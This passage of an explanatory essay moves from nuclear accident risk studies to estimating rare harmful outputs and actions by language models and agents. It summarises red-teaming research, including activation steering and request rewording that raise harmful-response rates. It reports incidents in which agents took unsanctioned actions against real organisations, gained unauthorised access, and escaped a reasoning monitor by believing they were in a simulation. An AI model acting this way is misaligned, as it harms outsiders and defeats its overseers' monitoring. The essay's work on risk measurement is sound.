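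In practice, regulators avoid this problem by limiting the list of accidents they consider. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, German regulators judge industrial sites by a set of reference accidents and do not assess frequencies. They leave out larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank or a fire that makes several containers fail at once. Leaving these out makes the method workable, but whoever draws up the list still has to decide which accidents are too far-fetched to include, and that is hard without some idea of their probability.

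### The worst-case study of nuclear accidents

American nuclear regulators tried both a worst-case study and a probabilistic one. The worst-case study was the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740. It estimated that the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

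The commission called such an accident extremely unlikely. A poll of experts suggested a probability of about 1 in a million per reactor per year, but the commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, WASH-740 therefore described a hazard rather than a risk. A 1965 update raised the worst case to about 45,000 deaths, mainly because reactors had become larger. Since the worst case assumed that the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed, making either more reliable would not have reduced the number of deaths.

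The commission tried to add probabilities to the update. Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes that one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two major accidents a year. A second method gave figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update until the threat of a lawsuit in 1973.

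Experts later disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put the probability below 1 in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Assuming that failures are independent can produce very low estimates. If each of four relays fails once in 1,000 times, all four fail together once in a trillion times. But if there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a shared manufacturing defect disables all four, the true probability is ten million times higher. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

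### The probabilistic study and its review

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) was much more systematic. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60. They used event trees, which start with a fault and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails, and fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. They estimated that the probability of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant.

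The following table compares their estimates for deadlier accidents with two limit lines. Both lines start from the Dutch value of 1 in 1,000 for one death.

| Deaths soon after the accident | Estimated yearly probability per reactor | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
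| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

With α = 1, the reactor is at least 100 times safer than the limit requires. With α = 2, it only just meets the limit for 100 deaths and exceeds the limit for 1,000 deaths by a factor of ten. The same estimates could therefore support opposite decisions, although the Dutch criterion is for industrial installations and is used here only as an illustration.

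The choice of severity measure also mattered. The table leaves out later cancer deaths. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million, Rasmussen's team estimated fewer than ten early deaths but 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, for a total of several thousand.

The team claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues concluded that this range was greatly understated, and that they could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. They blamed poor data, weak statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with a shared cause. They were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. But the team had given no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, which would make its estimates too high.

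Greater uncertainty can raise expected harm even when an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true probability is equally likely to be five times higher or five times lower than the estimate, the average is 2.6 times the estimate. If the factor is 100, the average is about 50 times the estimate.

The industry disagreed with the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with Lewis and colleagues. In January 1979, it withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented nuclear accidents as far less likely than other disasters of similar size.

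Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American companies had run their largest reactors for only about 300 reactor-years when Lewis and colleagues wrote. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 1.5 per cent. This suggests the estimate was too low, though a single accident is weak evidence. The accident caused no immediate deaths, as the study had predicted for the most likely kind of core melt.

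The study was more successful at identifying what could go wrong. The team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed much of the risk, whereas the commission had expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event caused by some enormous failure. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities did not reflect these findings. Wellock says the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident. WASH-740 could not have identified such weaknesses, because it assumed a huge accident and estimated only how many people it would harm.

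Lewis and colleagues wanted regulators to use the probabilistic method more widely, but rely more on the relative importance of different accidents than on their absolute probabilities. In a later study of reactor risks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the yearly probability of core damage as a range that typically spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

### When each rule is defensible

Expected harm is a good rule when accidents are frequent enough for total harm to stay close to its average, people can correct a fault after the first few accidents, and plausible errors in the probabilities would not change the decision. Scenario A at the crosswalk still ranks above C after a generous correction for a flawed model, so it makes sense to work on A before C. A's expected harm is only two and a half times B's, so the tester should check both probabilities before choosing between A and B.

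A steeper limit on large accidents is reasonable when one event could do lasting damage that the severity figure leaves out. The regulator should say how many additional expected deaths it would accept to avoid such an event, so that others can judge whether the slope is too steep. Conditional value at risk requires a share of the worst outcomes small enough to separate rare accidents from common ones, and enough data to estimate the average within that share.

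Where attackers are a realistic threat, the defender should plan for the most harmful attack that the attackers are able and likely to attempt. The frequency of past attacks should count for little if attackers can learn about a new weakness and act on it quickly.

Maximin is defensible when every outcome on the list has a known mechanism, protection requires little sacrifice, and the range of plausible probabilities is too wide to settle the choice. If the company in the braking example knows only that p is between 5 and 60 per cent, either setting could be better, and it is reasonable to choose the one that limits deaths to six. If the range is 1 to 10 per cent, the ordinary setting has fewer expected deaths across the whole range, so the company can choose it without knowing the exact probability.

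## Applying the method to language models and AI agents

Most of the crosswalk terms also apply to language models and to AI agents, which are models that act over many steps by running programs, browsing websites or sending messages.

| Term | At the crosswalk | For a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Driving software | The model, with its tools and safeguards |
| Disturbance | A pedestrian's movement, a sensor error | A prompt, a document, a difficult situation |
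| Behaviour model | How pedestrians usually move | The mix of real use |
| Failure | A collision | A harmful output or action |
| Exposure | How often the car meets someone near a crossing | How often people bring the model such requests or tasks |

One difference affects everything that follows. A language model normally chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can refuse a request 99 times and answer it the hundredth time. The failure probability therefore has two factors:

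P(failure) = Σ p(query) × p(harmful output given that query)

The first factor comes from the users and the second from the model. A tester who sends each query once learns very little about the second factor.

### What adversarial testing shows

Adversarial testers, often called red-teamers, look for the prompts and situations that bring out a model's worst behaviour. If the model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous substance even once, that is enough to disprove a claim that it lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards always hold. The result shows how bad the model's behaviour can get, but not how often anyone will send such a prompt.

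Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss common behaviour by trying the wrong kind of prompt. Rarity is less reassuring when the concern is deliberate misuse, because attackers search for weaknesses too. To judge the risk of accidents in ordinary use, the tester needs to know how often the behaviour occurs.

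### A million queries a day

Suppose each query has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful output, and users send a million queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use these figures to show why rare failures matter. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is

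1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The model would average one harmful output a day, although 37 per cent of days would pass without any, because some days would have two or more. The chance of at least one in a week is 99.9 per cent. At a billion queries a day, the model would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs.

A test set of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing this problem. By the 3/n rule, a clean result would be compatible with up to 3,000 harmful outputs per million queries. The tester would need about three million clean queries to lower that bound to 1 per million.

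### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from a test too small to produce any. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries every time a tester tries them, even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a billion.

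They then ask how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, since a larger crowd of users is more likely to include someone with an unusually effective one. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches. They found that it roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

To find the constants C and k, the program converts each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p), fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of n, and extends the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many distributions.

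For example, suppose 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 2.67 and then 1.78. So 1 in 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of at least about 1 in 460, and 1 in 100,000 should have one of at least about 1 in 60. A tester could therefore use 1,000 queries to predict the existence of a query that elicits a harmful response once in 60 attempts, even without seeing a harmful response in the test.

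In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models, two of them without safety training. To save time, they mostly used the tested model's word probabilities to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against larger sets, up to 1,000 times the size. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

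The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.3 to 4.0 (2,000 to 11,000 times) |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (320 times) |

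The line was clearly the better method, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72 per cent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000, and a developer who makes one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

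The direction of the errors is more encouraging. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the line produced them 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

The third row of the table matters because many weak queries can add up, even though no single query would look alarming. If 500,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of harmful outputs is five and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

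Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they left out substances for which the first 100 queries already included one that worked at least half the time. In the other, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do when it could act. The average error in the largest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

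The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could help a red-teamer decide between buying many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

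The largest gap in the evidence is scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because the line needs to be extended only slightly on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested, and in the red-teaming experiment the forecasts became more exaggerated the further ahead they went. The line also depends on only ten points, so a different sample of test queries can change its slope.

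### Estimating the risk of one query

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring one by repeated sampling is slow. Angell and colleagues propose a faster way. They first showed how little a single response reveals by sending 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five fairly small models with public weights. The requests used no tricks to get around the safeguards, and a separate model judged the responses.

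| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that can produce a failure, regardless of how often they do. A request that produces a failure once in 10,000 attempts counts as much as one that produces a failure every time.

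Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probabilities themselves, as de Gelder and colleagues did for cars. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, in a direction associated with harmful responses. They then sample from this version and correct for its difference from the original model.

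Shifting the activations too far makes the unsafe version produce responses that the original almost never would, and the tester learns little from these. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices, or let the original model finish a response that the unsafe one began. A program uses a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination.

The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing a harmful response. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and reduced the sampling needed by the most where the bad responses were rarest.

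The comparison is weak for very small probabilities. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which contain one harmful response on average if the probability is 1 in 10,000, and they excluded requests for which the plain samples contained none. The agreement is therefore good evidence for estimates well above 1 in 10,000, but little evidence for their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

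Their most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly raise the probability of a harmful response. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. If people used all 25 rewordings equally often and the other 24 never produced a harmful response, the average probability would be 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 times the figure for the original. A tester therefore has to sample the ways people phrase a request as well as the model's responses to it.

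Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of the rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst elicitation probability among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so most of the remaining requests were rewordings of ones in the first group. Predicting the worst probability for requests on a new topic would be harder.

The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also relies on a judge that makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small sets of single questions, with models that do not reason at length before answering. The unsafe version of the model also has to produce the kind of harm being estimated. If testers shift it towards answering forbidden questions, it may rarely give the dangerously wrong medical advice that the original sometimes gives, and the estimate for that harm will usually be too low.

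### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Counts for agents are scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one after an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and has found no resulting harm.

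Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. AISI also gives enough detail to divide the runs by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The 8 per cent therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If every run had used Mythos 5 and it had behaved the same way, the figure would have been about 21 per cent. The observed rate of zero for the other five models is compatible with a true combined rate of up to about 7 per cent.

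The actions were not independent either. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left online. The 19 actions are therefore much weaker evidence about frequency than 19 separate accidents would be.

The test conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses these conditions and adds that the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

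The incident proves that the behaviour is possible, which was the purpose of testing under permissive conditions. AISI would have learned less about the models' limits if the filters had been on.

### From a test rate to a deployment rate

To get a deployment rate, a tester would have to divide real use into kinds of situation and add up, over all of them,

share of real use × chance of a harmful action × chance that the safeguards miss it

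AISI's runs give a rough value of 21 per cent for the second factor, the chance that the agent misbehaves, in one situation. Suppose, using invented figures for the rest, that 1 in 100,000 real sessions resembles the test and that safeguards miss 5 per cent of the cases in which the agent misbehaves. A harmful action would then get through in about 1 in 10 million sessions, or about once a day if there are 10 million sessions a day.

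The other 99,999 sessions in every 100,000, the ordinary ones, may matter more. If each had a 1 in a million chance of a harmful action that gets past the safeguards, they would add ten such actions a day. The 122 runs can't be used to estimate that chance, because none of them was an ordinary session. The tester's sampling distribution, q, was zero for most of real use, and importance weighting can't correct for that.

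Estimating the first factor requires logs of what people ask agents to do. Estimating the second requires many independent runs, with correct prompts and the usual instructions, on both ordinary and difficult tasks. Estimating the third requires running the same tasks with the safeguards on.

Anthropic's published figures for a related set of incidents give very different probabilities depending on which runs are counted. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cyber evaluations, involving seven runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many other evaluations, found no further cases as serious, which makes the rate one run in about 69 million. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from cyber evaluations in which a model might have had internet access. It found three of the incidents, involving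 six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time.

All three figures can be correct because each has a different denominator. The simulation concentrated on the situation where the model had already failed, while most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity to fail. None of them is a deployment rate, since the transcripts came from training and testing, not customers.

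Anthropic also checked whether safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

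### When use changes

A developer can estimate the mix of real use from past queries or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they say that real adversaries may adapt. Ordinary users also adapt their requests to what a model can do. Once a model can manage a company's accounts, people will ask it to, and last year's logs will contain few such requests.

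Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for insurers in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so they expect risk models built on past losses to lag behind. They recommend that insurers use performance tests as a partial substitute for claims data. Tests make the estimates more current, but insurers still face the problem of converting a test rate into a deployment rate.

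Monitoring after release can correct the estimates as use changes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would rise before failures became common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged release with live monitoring, partly because the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic. Staged release limits exposure while developers gather data, but it helps less when a harm is so severe that even one case is unacceptable.

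### When a model detects the test

A language model may infer from its surroundings that it is being tested, whereas a pedestrian's path gives driving software no sign that it is in a simulator. AISI says it cannot rule out that models behave differently for this reason in its tests for sabotage of safety research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

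Anthropic's results suggest that a model can behave worse when it detects a test. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the simulated replications, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have stopped on a real network, 30 per cent is too high. People usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves better when it detects a test and the measured rate is too low.

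However, such statements are not reliable evidence of what a model would do. Mythos 5 had also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it was connected to the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Test detection could therefore cause errors in either direction, and a tester cannot correct for them by multiplying by a fixed factor.

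The choice of tests can reverse a comparison between models. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in simulated cyberattacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be true if Astra is worse in one kind of situation and better in most others. Which model is safer in use depends on how often each situation arises.

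### Long tasks

An agent's chance of failure grows with the length of its task. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one error is 0.1 per cent over 10 steps and 9.5 per cent over 1,000. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

If the length of tasks doubled every four months and the error rate per step stayed the same, the chance of failure per task would rise about eightfold in a year, as long as it remained small. A developer would have to cut the error rate per step by seven-eighths to keep the chance of failure per task the same.

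Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that wrongly decides it is allowed to attack a target will probably act on that decision for hundreds of steps, so failures will be fewer but longer. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. Treating the steps as independent gives a reasonable first estimate for slips, such as deleting the wrong file, but a poor one for bad plans. For bad plans, the tester should count whole tasks, as AISI did when it reported 10 runs as well as 19 actions.

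Long tasks make importance sampling harder too. Angell and colleagues explain that the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If each turn's weight were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the weight of a 20-turn conversation would be off by a factor of about a million, and one or two conversations could dominate the estimate. The tester also needs a model of how the user replies at each turn, and errors in that model carry over into the estimate.

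### Scoring the harm

Most of these studies reduce severity to yes or no. The StrongREJECT judge gives each response a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 or more as harmful. An insulting paragraph and a workable plan for fraud can both reach that threshold. The judge also scores only the text, but the harm depends on who reads it, what they do with it and whether they could have found it elsewhere.

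An agent's actions are easier to connect to consequences, but those consequences can depend on luck. In the most serious of AISI's cases, a person checked what the agent had done and refused to approve it. A tester who scored severity by the actual outcome would record almost nothing, even though the plausible outcome was a serious attack. AISI rated each event by its potential for real-world harm, which is the better choice for deciding what to fix. Estimating expected harm would also require the probability that nobody intervenes.

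*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use for bad loans. The expected harm from an agent is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. An agent that can change a million customers' records has a far higher expected harm than one that can change a single customer's record, even if both are equally likely to make a mistake. Blast radius is often the easiest factor to control, because a company can give the agent less access. The paper's numbers are only illustrative.

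They also warn that agents built on the same model can fail together. Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. If they all come from one shared defect, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 agents fail at once. Testing each company's agent separately would not reveal which case applies.
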